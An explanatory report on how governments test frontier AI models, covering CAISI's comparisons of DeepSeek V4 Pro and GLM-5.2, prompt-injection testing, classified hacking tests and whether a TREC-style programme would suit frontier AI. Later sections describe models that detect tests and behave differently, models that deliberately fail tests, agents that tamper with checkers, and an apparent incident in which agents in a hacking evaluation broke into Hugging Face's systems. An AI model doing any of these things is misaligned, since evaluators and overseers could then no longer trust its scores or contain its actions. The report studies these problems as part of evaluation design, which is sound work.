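Enclaves protect customers from a cloud company as long as it doesn't collude with the chip's manufacturer. In the pilot, Google owned the model and wasn't supposed to see the prompts, but it also owned the cloud and supplied some uninspected code and the service that verified the enclave. This arrangement makes an accidental leak much less likely than an ordinary promise not to store prompts does. It offers weaker protection against a deliberate leak by Google. Using another company's cloud and an independent verifier would help, though Google would then have to trust them with its weights.

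Trask and colleagues, many of whom work for Google, report no scores from either part, so the pilot is evidence that the method can run but doesn't show how safe the model is. It is still a clear advance on a 2024 trial in which Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public dataset.

The method still has to work for larger models. The pilot used one graphics chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips just to hold its weights, and the chips would have to exchange data securely. Trask and colleagues estimate that an enclave adds less than 5% to the computing required, and they see legal agreements and code review as the main obstacle. An evaluator that had to repeat the agreements and review for each new model could test only a few models.

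An enclave also does nothing about adaptive reuse, since the developer could still tune its model to the scores.

### Questions that outsiders cannot check

OpenAI's engineers could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified because they could read its tasks. When the items are secret, outsiders have to rely on the evaluator and the data provider to find mistakes. In the double-blind pilot, even Google couldn't dispute a mark by pointing to an unclear prompt or a misread response. If an outside geneticist could see AITE's images, they might quickly work out why the example model did worse than guessing.

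Readers can't inspect the labels themselves, so they can only judge the evaluator's description of its checks. For the quantum-dot test, NIST reports that four experts independently inspected all the labelled diagrams and agreed with the labels. For the genome test, it reports that earlier work had validated the labelling method and that an expert spot-checked the data, but not how many images the expert looked at. If the expert checked 100 at random and found no mistakes, as many as 3% of the labels, or 300 images, could still be wrong. That would hardly matter for a model with an error of 0.56, but it would matter a great deal when comparing two models with errors of 0.02 and 0.03.

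An evaluator can have outside experts review the items in confidence, or publish the items when it replaces the test. Confidential review still requires the public to trust the reviewers, and publication comes too late to correct decisions based on the scores. Some items, such as the weapons-related questions in governments' national-security tests, must stay secret even after the test ends.

For less sensitive tests, the evaluator could release a small random sample while the test is still in use. If outsiders examined 200 of the 10,000 genome images and found mistakes in 10% of them, they could estimate the whole test's error rate to within about four percentage points. NIST would have to retire those 200 images but would keep 98% of the test.

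## How governments test frontier models today

Governments mostly test frontier models under a private agreement with each developer, whereas TREC invites many groups to enter a common test. The main civilian tester in the United States is a centre within NIST. The Biden administration established it as the AI Safety Institute under a 2023 executive order, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). A different part of NIST runs AITE.

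### Access before release

Developers take part voluntarily. MeriTalk reports that CAISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The agreements let government evaluators test models before and after release, including in classified settings. Staff from other agencies can join through the TRAINS Taskforce.

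Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models. The figure comes from NIST and is hard to interpret without a breakdown, because one model may account for several evaluations and an evaluation could be anything from a short check to weeks of work.

Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. Suppose a model can complete 60 of 100 hacking tasks, but a filter blocks half of its attempts. It will score about 30%, which reflects what an ordinary customer could do with it but badly understates what someone could do after finding a way around the filter. Evaluators who want to measure both have to test the model twice, with and without the filter.

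A model usually has both model-level safeguards, which are refusals it learned in training, and system-level safeguards, which are separate programs that check requests and answers. In the ability tests for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI used versions of three US models with the system-level safeguards turned off. The model-level safeguards stayed on, so the scores may still be somewhat below the models' full ability.

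### One comparison in detail

In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on nine benchmarks. It had committed to the set beforehand, so it could not drop benchmarks whose results it disliked (CAISI, 2026).

Two of the nine benchmarks were not public. CAISI built one, PortBench, in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language. Hidden tests then check the new version. The other was the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that a few outside parties may have seen. The table gives scores in percent.

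| Test | Items | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Public | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | Public | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| PortBench (programming) | Private | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| FrontierScience | Public | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles) | Semi-private | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |
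| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Public | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |

CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on rented servers with the settings its developer recommended. It then reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond to check that it had set the model up correctly, since a badly configured model would score below its actual ability.

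For tasks that take many steps, CAISI gave each model the same agent software and the same budget, measured in weighted tokens. Each token the model writes counts as 1, each new token it reads counts as 0.23, and every token it receives, including repeats, adds 0.02. Repeats matter because an agent typically receives the whole conversation again at each step.

For example, an agent might write 200,000 tokens, read 500,000 new ones, and receive 20 million in total over the task. It would use 200,000 + 115,000 + 400,000, or 715,000 weighted tokens. That is within the million CAISI allowed on PortBench and the hacking test, but over the 500,000 it allowed on SWE-bench Verified. An equal budget makes the comparison fairer but can still favour a model that uses fewer tokens. CAISI warns that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences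 in prompts, agent software and budgets.

### From nine scores to eight months

CAISI combined the results with a method from school testing called item response theory. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − δ))).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from a table of results, which in this case covered 16 benchmarks and 35 models, and converts the abilities to a scale like chess ratings. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. These ratings imply that on a task DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

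In DeepSeek's own results, its model performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. On CAISI's tests, it performed closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old, so CAISI concluded that the model was about eight months behind the leading US models.

DeepSeek's model trailed Opus 4.6 by 16 and 17 points on the two non-public tests but by only five on SWE-bench Verified. Contamination could explain the difference, but a simpler explanation is that the model was weaker at some kinds of task, which DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks did not cover. It also trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 points on the public hacking test, and relative to GPT-5.4 mini, it did about as well on PortBench as on SWE-bench Verified. The mathematics tests could hardly show a gap, since every model scored at least 90%.

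CAISI's presentation was also somewhat selective. One chart compares the benchmarks DeepSeek chose with a group on which DeepSeek's model lagged, and leaves out others on which it did well. The prior commitment applied to the full set of tests, so the overall rating is better evidence than that chart.

The overall rating still depends on which tests CAISI includes. It gave equal weight to five subject areas, and the ARC puzzles were the only abstract-reasoning test among the nine, so they could count for as much as a fifth of the result. In July, CAISI found that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was about as capable as a US model released six months earlier. The July rating used 15 benchmarks and left out the ARC puzzles, on which DeepSeek's model had trailed badly, so the two ratings don't show that the gap shrank from eight months to six.

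PortBench may also be less well hidden from US developers than from Chinese ones. For the July comparison, CAISI downloaded the Chinese models and ran them itself, but reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services. Testing the US models therefore sent PortBench tasks through computers outside CAISI's control, where they could leak. In March 2026, CAISI began working with OpenMined, whose software coordinated Google's double-blind pilot, on ways to keep data confidential during tests.

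### Testing the safeguards

CAISI's July assessment also tested whether GLM-5.2 would help with harmful work, this time comparing it with the publicly available versions of US models. In the hacking tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but it never refused on ten longer tasks that required turning a known flaw in a web browser's code into a working attack.

A user who didn't state a malicious purpose could therefore still get the help. Thirty requests are also too few to separate models with similar refusal rates, since one changed answer moves the rate by more than three percentage points. These tests measure only how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2 through prompts, but the model is open-weight, so anyone can also remove its safeguards.

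In a separate test, CAISI hid instructions in the emails, calendar entries and documents that an AI agent had to read, to see whether it would follow them. For each model and type of task, CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks on one set of cases and picked the most successful. It then measured that attack's success on another set, so a lucky choice could not inflate the result. None of the public attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2.

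### What the developer and the public learn

NIST said the May agreements would help it exchange information with companies and lead to "voluntary product improvements", according to Cybersecurity Dive. Those improvements are a good reason to give developers detailed feedback, but the feedback makes the test harder to reuse, because a company that sees which requests got past its safeguards can block those without becoming much better at blocking similar ones.

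The public learns much less from these tests than the developer does. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, wrote in a LinkedIn post quoted by Cybersecurity Dive that CAISI should publish what it tests for as well as whom it tests with. The DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 reports include the scores and most of the settings, but anyone could download those models. An evaluation of an unreleased American model may involve trade secrets as well as dangerous information.

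In June 2026 the administration reportedly restricted publication further by telling CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to a *Wall Street Journal* report based on unnamed sources. CAISI was expected to continue its evaluations internally. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, telling the *Journal* that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

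Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to two White House officials about the report and asked them to let CAISI publish its research to the extent possible. His letter, reproduced in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), relies on press reports, so it does not independently confirm the pause.

If there was a complete pause, it was short. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and released it on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). The officials may have lifted the pause, or it may never have applied to Chinese models. The July report included scores for Anthropic's Mythos Preview only as a comparison. Anthropic had at first withheld that model from general release.

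### The classified hacking tests

The order behind the reported pause was Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It directed the Treasury secretary and the heads of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.

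Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes how the process should work:

1. The agencies set a classified threshold for hacking ability.
2. The NSA's director decides whether a model meets it and is therefore a "covered frontier model".
3. The government asks participating developers for access to covered models for up to 30 days before the first release to trusted partners, such as firms that run critical infrastructure.

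An earlier draft of the order reportedly allowed 90 days. Thirty days may be enough to run automated tests, since CAISI finished its GLM-5.2 assessment 22 days after the model came out. But the shorter period leaves less time for experts to look for unexpected abilities, or for a developer to fix a problem and have the government retest the model.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that, according to a White House official, the government completed its voluntary testing framework by the early August deadline. Weeks earlier, AI agents had broken into real companies' systems. The agencies had agreed on a testing procedure, but talks about the next steps were still under way. The framework's completion is not evidence that they had tested any model under it.

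Secrecy keeps the hacking tasks away from attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the tasks for faults or judging whether the threshold is sensible. Even the developer may not get full results, because the order lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. A company could learn that its model exceeds the threshold without learning which abilities were responsible.

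### The position in December 2026

CAISSI appears to remain responsible for unclassified testing going into December. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still described it in late November as industry's main contact in the government for testing, with voluntary agreements and a focus on cyberattacks, biological risks and chemical weapons. CAISSI is also responsible for assessing foreign models, including whether they contain hidden backdoors. The NSA and the other agencies are responsible for the classified cyber tests under the June order, although CAISSI's job includes coordinating with defence and intelligence bodies.

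The division is not entirely clear-cut, because companies' agreements with CAISI already allowed classified testing. People familiar with the matter told the *Journal* in June that some officials believed the order was giving a new group work that CAISI already did. In November, the news section of CAISI's page still featured the July assessment of GLM-5.2, so CAISI was evidently not publishing model assessments often.

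### DualChem

CAISSI also helps to build new tests. In October 2026, Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests and data sets, published the first benchmark from its partnership with the centre. The benchmark, DualChem, has 600 chemistry questions on subjects such as designing molecules and making compounds. Experts wrote the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them.

DualChem measures how accurately a model answers deliberately ambiguous chemistry questions and whether it identifies the risk. A question about a chemical process, for example, may come from someone making a medicine or someone making a poison, whereas a request for a nerve-agent recipe is easy to recognise as dangerous.

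Scale tested about 30 frontier models on DualChem. They typically answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. With 600 questions, the 95% margin of error on a score of 67% is nearly four points either way, so the test can distinguish strong models from average ones but not the top few from each other. It is also unclear what score is desirable, because a more accurate model is more useful to both chemists and poisoners.

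The results on judgment are more worrying. Models' assessments of how serious a question's risks were differed considerably from experts'. Even when a model identified a possible harmful use, it usually answered the question. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the questions were held out and that no model had been exposed to them before. FedScoop does not say whether Scale, CAISSI or both keep them. Scale must have had them while writing and running the test, so the government was not the only one with access. If Scale tested closed models through their ordinary interfaces, the questions also reached the developers' computers.

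### Britain and the international network

The UK's AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, also tests models before release with developers' voluntary cooperation. In late 2024, it and its US counterpart jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI and published the results. Each institute ran its own tests, so together they covered more than either would have alone. But when two institutes use different tasks, a difference between their scores may come from the tasks rather than from how the institutes ran them.

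The UK institute developed Inspect, a free program for running evaluations, and CAISI used Inspect's built-in agent when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Sharing software removes one source of disagreement between institutes' scores, but the scores could still differ if the institutes chose different prompts or budgets. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, scores on the mathematics tests fell by 5–10% when a prompt recommended by Z.ai was left out.

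Britain and the United States also belong to an international network of government AI institutes, which began in November 2024 with ten members. In its first joint exercise, members tested the same open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on general knowledge, several languages, and whether it invented facts when summarising text. Later exercises also tested AI agents.

These exercises are almost the reverse of TREC, where one evaluator scores many systems to see how they differ. Here, several institutes give one model the same questions and learn about their own methods. If one gets 70% and another 76%, on enough questions that chance can't explain the gap, their procedures must differ. They can then compare prompts, settings and marking to find the cause, which is worth doing before anyone relies on either institute's scores.

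The network now calls itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. NIST reports that the network published a list of key practices and open questions for evaluators in early 2026, and that the UK institute and CAISI did further joint work that year. This work does not let the network require developers to submit models, nor does it establish an agreed pass mark.

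### Draft rules for evaluators

In early 2026, NIST opened public comment on NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to good practice in using automated benchmarks to evaluate language models. NIST asks evaluators to decide what they want to measure before choosing a benchmark, to design and check the test procedure, and to report the results in enough detail for readers to interpret them. The report should include the uncertainty in the scores and the limits of what they show.

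For example, an evaluator might want to know whether a model can maintain a company's software. Short programming puzzles would measure this poorly, however carefully the evaluator ran them. Even with a more suitable test, the evaluator should report the model's version, the prompt, the tools and budget the model had, the number of runs per task, and the margin of error. Another evaluator could then repeat the test, or at least see why its own score differs.

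CAISI's DeepSeek report follows much of this advice. It names the settings, gives the budgets and warns that its SWE-bench Verified scores are low. Outsiders can't repeat PortBench without its tasks. CAISI could still publish more about the test without releasing the tasks, and in May it promised a detailed description.

The AI 800-2 guide is voluntary and still appears to be a draft as of December 2026. NIST's AI updates for the year include two other reports in the series, AI 800-3 on statistics and AI 800-4 on monitoring models after release, but no final version of AI 800-2.

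## Whether a TREC-style programme would suit frontier AI

In its draft guide, NIST asks evaluators to run their own tests well. A programme modelled on TREC would go further by giving every developer the same test. Companies would enter their models, and NIST would set new questions each year and publish every entrant's scores.

TREC succeeded partly because search researchers shared a task, dozens of groups took part, and most had more to gain from learning than from cheating. Frontier AI differs enough that some parts of the arrangement would fail, though others would still work.

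### A common task

In TREC's original tasks, every system ranked documents. A frontier model can write software, answer medical questions or operate other programs, so a single score for all of these tasks would depend on how the evaluator weighted them.

Researchers disagree about how to test frontier models. *Envisioning a Thriving Ecosystem for Testing & Evaluating Advanced AI*, a comment submitted to NIST by Gruetzemacher, Kilian and colleagues (2024), describes four schools of thought. Engineers at bodies like NIST want to certify systems with careful measurement. Machine-learning researchers compare scores on benchmarks. A newer group, close to the AI companies, looks for dangerous abilities by attacking models and stress-testing them. The fourth school borrows from psychology and tries to measure the underlying abilities that explain a model's performance across many tasks.

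TREC has about 200 test collections for dozens of search tasks, according to NIST's *Text REtrieval Conference (TREC)*, so it has never had to choose one task for everybody. An AI programme could likewise have separate tracks for programming, chemistry or summarising documents, and drop each one when it stops being useful.

Tracks would suit benchmarks better than other kinds of testing. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the British AI Security Institute's report on its first year, describes two methods that would be hard to turn into a shared test. In red teaming, experts adapt their questions to a model's replies, so no two models get the same questions. In an uplift study, researchers compare people who use the model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. The institute warns against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone, so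 a TREC-style programme could replace only part of what governments do now.

### Few developers, but many possible participants

TREC had 73 groups in 2025, while only a handful of companies develop frontier models. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, says technical expertise in advanced AI is similarly concentrated. Losing one of 73 groups hardly changes the results, but if one of five companies dropped out after a bad year, the test would lose a fifth of its subjects, and perhaps the one the public most needs to know about.

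A small group of participants also finds fewer of the test's mistakes. Pooling depends on documents from many different systems, although a test with fixed answers, such as a mathematics exam, doesn't need a pool.

Universities and small firms could also take part. They build agents around other companies' models, and this software can matter as much as the model, as the two ARC-AGI-3 scores of 62.7% and 99.9% showed. If ten teams each connected their software to the same four models, NIST would get 40 runs and could estimate how much of each score came from the model and how much from the software. Developers are unlikely to publish that comparison for their own products. This version of the programme would be much more like TREC, with a research community that has reasons to share its methods.

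### Honest participants

TREC lets groups run their own systems and trusts them to follow the rules. Trusting companies in this way would be unwise when their sales may depend on the result. A company could let staff correct the answers, or use far more computing power on each question than it does for its customers.

NIST can prevent much of this by sending the questions to the model itself and choosing the settings. But it can't easily tell whether the company later sells the same model. To check, it could hold back 200 questions and ask them through an ordinary customer's account after release. If the model scored 80% on the original 1,000 questions, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the two scores would be about six percentage points. The check would therefore catch a company that had substituted a much better model for the test, but not one that had made small adjustments.

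### A year is a long time

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into an index of models' capabilities, and the median time between changes of leader on that index is about seven weeks. The Atlantic Council (2026) counts about eighteen new frontier models, or roughly one every two weeks. TREC's 2026 schedule left most groups waiting one to four months for their scores. A model that led the field when it was tested on such a schedule might have lost the lead once or twice before anyone saw the result.

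Only the question-writing needs to follow a yearly cycle, though. NIST could prepare a set each year and test models as they arrive. The AI Security Institute's experience suggests this is practical. The institute estimates that automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and a report. Tests with more manual work take another week or two, and the most thorough take several weeks.

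Testing models as they arrive has its own drawback, because the questions are no longer unseen after their first use. A company that released four models in a year would receive the same questions four times if it ran the models on its own servers. NIST could divide 1,000 questions into four batches and use a new batch each quarter, but the margin of error on a score of 80% would then double, from 2.5 to 5 points.

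### Research or sales

NIST calls TREC's research precompetitive, and TREC restricts advertising so that participants can risk a bad result. AI companies put benchmark scores in their launch announcements, so a company might refuse to enter a test whose results it couldn't advertise. Customers and governments would also want to compare the products, and TREC's scores are not meant for that.

Companies can benefit from a test without advertising it. IBM, in an account quoted by NIST, said that insights from taking part in TREC helped improve its products and services. AI companies could learn from a shared test in the same way, and they would probably value a private list of their models' mistakes.

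But AI companies are unlikely to hold meetings like TREC's. Rowe and colleagues found that researchers there openly discussed where their systems had failed, which is unusual even among academics. A company that explained why its model had failed would be helping its rivals fix theirs. NIST should accept that companies will use the scores for marketing, and should make the test hard to game. That means it has to run the models itself, limit attempts and publish every result.

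### Questions that have to stay secret

After each round, NIST releases its topics and judgments, so outsiders can find mistakes and later researchers can reuse the material. It could do the same with most questions about programming or mathematics, but not with questions that test whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent.

A programme could publish its harmless tracks and keep the dangerous ones closed, but then nobody outside would check the most important tests. Under the June 2026 executive order, the director of the NSA helps to set the standard for the classified hacking tests and also decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed that the Department of Defense bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. Their contracts restrict other work, so they don't depend on money from AI companies,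 and they already have secure buildings and suitable staff. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

These centres could catch a badly designed question. They would offer less protection against political pressure, because the government pays them. The federation also accepts that another assessor would add time and cost, and the agencies have at most 30 days with each model before release.

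### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a conventional search engine, which returns the same list whether or not someone is scoring it, a capable language model may detect that a request looks like a test and respond differently. That would undermine tests of its behaviour.

Suppose model A helps with 20% of harmful requests in ordinary use. In the test, it recognises three-quarters of the requests as artificial and refuses them, so its measured rate is 5%. Model B helps with 10% of harmful requests and never recognises a test, so its measured rate is 10%. The test shows A helping half as often as B, when in ordinary use A helps twice as often. A larger test would only make the wrong result look more certain, and fresh questions wouldn't help if they looked just as artificial.

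The best remedy is to make the requests realistic. The AI Security Institute suggests taking prompts from recorded conversations between AI systems and the kind of user the evaluator is worried about. An evaluator could also compare a model's test answers with its answers to similar requests from real customers. That comparison would require the company's cooperation and access to its records, which raises privacy problems.

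TREC can assume that every participant wants a high score, but a company that hopes to release a model without restrictions would prefer a low score on a test of hacking or weapons knowledge. The AI Security Institute reports concern that AI systems might in future be manipulated to fail particular tests. TREC's rules don't protect against this because they are designed to prevent inflated scores.

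An evaluator can look for hidden ability by giving the model better tools or by training it briefly on similar tasks. If a few dozen examples raised its score from 20% to 70%, the model probably had most of the ability already. Evaluators would need much deeper access to do this than to send questions, and the institute admits that it is far from able to find the upper limit of what a model can do.

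### Agents that interfere with a test

An AI agent can also look for ways around the test. In July 2026, according to the testing organisation METR, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

TREC scores ranked lists of documents, which can't attack the scoring computer, so it has no defence against AI agents that could. If companies ran agents on their own machines and sent in only the final answers, NIST wouldn't know whether an agent had solved a problem, found the solution online or tampered with the program that checks it. NIST would need to run the agents on isolated machines and keep a full record of what they did. Someone would also have to read at least a sample of those records.

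TREC usually judges results only after participants have submitted their runs, so there is no answer key to steal beforehand. An AI test could get the same protection by having experts mark the answers after the agents have finished. This would work for essays or research reports, but it is less practical for programming tasks, where testing is quick and cheap because it relies on automatic checks that the evaluator usually writes in advance.

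### What TREC's economic return can tell us

The economic case for government-run tests is the market failure described earlier, in which each company waits for another to pay for a test that benefits them all. Rowe and colleagues tried to measure TREC's benefit by asking what would have happened without it.

Their first plan was to ask researchers how much time and money TREC had saved them. Researchers struggled to answer, and some said they would have studied something else entirely. The team therefore used contingent valuation, a method that environmental economists use to put a price on clean air and other things that nobody buys. Each respondent played a bidding game:

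1. The survey asked whether TREC's resources had contributed at least a certain amount of value to the respondent's organisation.
2. If the answer was yes, it asked again with a higher amount. If the answer was no, it asked with a lower one.
3. It continued until the answer changed, and took the highest amount that the respondent had accepted.

The first amount depended on the size of the organisation. The formula was

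(M + N × R × V × P) × X,

where M is an annual data membership fee ($200,000 for a company and $20,000 for a university), N is the number of search researchers, R is the share of them that the respondent could speak for, V is the yearly cost of one researcher (about $146,000), P is a percentage that starts at 50, and X is the number of years the organisation had used TREC.

For a company with ten researchers and five years of use, whose respondent could speak for all ten, the opening question would be about $4.7 million. A "yes" would raise the figure to $6.1 million and a "no" would lower it to $2.8 million. Someone with no clear idea of the value may well settle near the first number they see. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge this starting-point bias and say better methods needed more respondents than they could count on.

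They then estimated the benefits to organisations that hadn't replied, in proportion to research spending. They discounted all amounts to 1991 at 7% a year.

| | Respondents' organisations only | With the estimate for others |
|---|---|---|
| Total benefits, 1992–2009 | $105 million | $153 million |
| Discounted benefits | $53.3 million | $80.7 million |
| Discounted costs | $15.9 million | $15.9 million |
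| Benefit per dollar | $3.35 | $5.07 |

Companies accounted for $90 million of the $105 million total, but only 28 of the survey's 93 American respondents worked for companies. Rowe and colleagues also concede that people who had benefited from TREC were more likely to reply.

The cost is slightly uncertain too. Total investment is $41.7 million in the study's text but $29.0 million in its table. The higher figure is probably a mistake, because the items in the table add up to $29.0 million and Link, Rowe and Wood (2011), three of the study's four authors, later gave about $29 million. If the higher figure were right and the spending had followed the same pattern over the years, the return would still be roughly $2.30 to $3.50 per dollar.

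Even if respondents overstated the benefits threefold, TREC's benefits would still cover its costs at the lower published ratio. That ratio also excludes the benefits to people who used better search engines. On average, respondents thought that improvements in search engines since 1999 let people find things 215% faster by 2009, and they credited TREC with 32% of this. Rowe and colleagues sensibly kept these guesses out of the calculation.

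The result doesn't transfer easily to frontier AI. Some of the companies in the survey said they would have paid for data and methods of the same quality themselves, while most academics said they couldn't have afforded to. Large AI companies already build their own tests, so a public test would save them less money than it would save universities and small firms. The main value of a public test would be in showing people which models are dangerous or unreliable, and RTI didn't try to measure that kind of benefit.

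A programme for frontier AI would also cost much more than TREC, which cost about $1.5 million a year. IFP, a think tank that works on innovation policy, wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, although this would pay for much more than benchmarks. Before adjusting for inflation, one year of that funding would about equal TREC's estimated benefits over ten years. The programme could still be worth the money if its tests prevented even one serious cyberattack, but RTI's study provides no evidence that they would.

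### Who should run the tests

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) makes a different case for public testing. It compares nine systems of inspection in high-risk industries, including aviation, telecommunications and medical software. Public bodies did more of the work where an error could badly hurt outsiders, where the risks were uncertain, where inspectors needed sensitive information, and where checking a company's claims was expensive. In aviation, public bodies were heavily involved at every stage. Private inspectors checked the security of radio devices under public oversight.

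Advanced AI resembles aviation in these respects, so Stein and colleagues want governments to take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. Private firms, under public supervision, could handle ordinary tests that only involve sending a model questions and reading its answers. By that logic, governments are least needed to run these ordinary tests, which are the part of AI testing most like TREC.

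The study looked at who carries out inspections but didn't measure whether they work, and nine cases can't show that public inspection causes better results. Public inspection may be common only because it is an old practice. The argument about sensitive information is more convincing, because a private firm has no right to see classified material about weapons or hostile groups. The AI Security Institute makes the same point about its own work. It also says that an evaluator with no commercial interest in a model can give the public more confidence in a company's claims.

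Gruetzemacher and colleagues want more public money for NIST and its AI institute, and a national centre for testing. They also warn that politics could damage this work, either through Congress or politically motivated management of the agencies. CAISI was reportedly ordered in June 2026 to pause its public reports. If so, that is the kind of interference they warned about.

Jensen and Reynolds make the clearest argument for keeping governments out in *Why Tocqueville Would Embrace AI Benchmarking*, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published on 28 July 2025. Alexis de Tocqueville, the 19th-century French writer on American democracy, thought that citizens protected their freedom by forming associations. Jensen and Reynolds believe that such associations should test AI, free of direct control by government or business. A company may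 exaggerate what its system can do, and an agency that has already adopted the system may not want to find out that it is unreliable.

Their own benchmark is an example of a test that a government might handle badly. They asked language models what countries should do in international crises and found that some models recommended force much more often than others. Such questions have no answer key, so a government that scored the answers would be making a political judgment. It might also dislike a benchmark that implied criticism of its own policy.

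Jensen and Reynolds do propose public funding for universities and other non-profit organisations, along with regular hearings in Congress. Reynolds repeats the request for federal funding in CSIS's *Toward Reliable AI, from the Bottom Up*. Because a government can stop funding a test, Jensen and Reynolds also propose that several private foundations support several benchmarks, so that no single funder can shut all of them down.

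TREC already addresses some of their concerns. Outsiders propose and run most of its tracks, a committee chooses among them, and NIST publishes every run. Voorhees's slides in *TREC* describe NIST as neither a regulator nor a defence agency, with its own annual funding from Congress. They also note that a presidential appointee heads it. A publication date fixed by law would protect the results better than NIST's reputation does, because officials would have to break the law openly to hide a result.

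### Access, capacity and the official score

Government testers also depend on companies' goodwill. A tester that needs a company's permission to see its next model has a reason to avoid embarrassing the company over the current one. Stein and colleagues therefore want regulators to guarantee access. The problem is less serious for a TREC-style test of released models, because anyone can download an open-weight model and NIST can buy access to most of the others, so NIST could publish results even for companies that declined to take part.

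A shortage of staff is harder to fix. Stein and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of public employees to inspect advanced AI, as they already have for nuclear safety. TREC keeps its costs down by using volunteers, but volunteers can't sign agreements to handle secret models every two weeks.

Continuous testing is an alternative to a yearly test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends it for the Department of Defense, with shared tasks and measures. This would suit an agency that has to decide every month whether to install an update, but it also creates many more opportunities to tune a system to the test.

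A single official score could do harm even if NIST calculated it perfectly. If government buyers required 85% on one test, companies would concentrate on that test, and a fault in it would affect every purchase. Jensen and Reynolds cite Raji and colleagues, who argued that no truly general benchmark exists and that presenting any data set as one is dangerous. Several tracks with different organisers would reduce this risk, provided that NIST didn't average their scores. The AI Security Institute thinks the science is too young for an independent test to certify that a system is safe, which is another reason to avoid a pass mark.

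### Three ways to build the test

An evaluator could hold a blind round each year with fresh questions, as TREC does. It could instead keep a large secret test and use it on every new model, as NIST plans to do with AITE. Or it could follow TRECVID by keeping a progress set fixed for several years and releasing no scores until the end.

| | Yearly blind round | Standing sequestered test | Progress set scored late |
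|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the first result | Months | Days or weeks | Years |
| Can developers tune to the scores? | No, each round has new items | Yes, if they submit repeatedly | Not until the scores come out |
| Can developers learn the items? | Only after the round begins | Yes, if the model runs on their servers | Yes, if the model runs on their servers |
| Comparison between years | Poor | Good while the items stay secret | Good while the items stay secret |
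| Can outsiders check the items? | Yes, after the round | Only when the test ends | Only when the test ends |

Suppose an evaluator can produce 1,000 questions over five years. It can write them all at the start and reuse them every year, or write 200 new ones each year. The table shows the 95% margins of error, in percentage points, for models that score about 80%. The comparisons between two models assume that exactly one of them is right on 15% of the questions.

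| | Same 1,000 items every year | 200 fresh items a year |
|---|---|---|
| One model's score | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Gap between two models in the same year | 2.4 | 5.4 |
| Change between two years | 2.4 | 7.8 |

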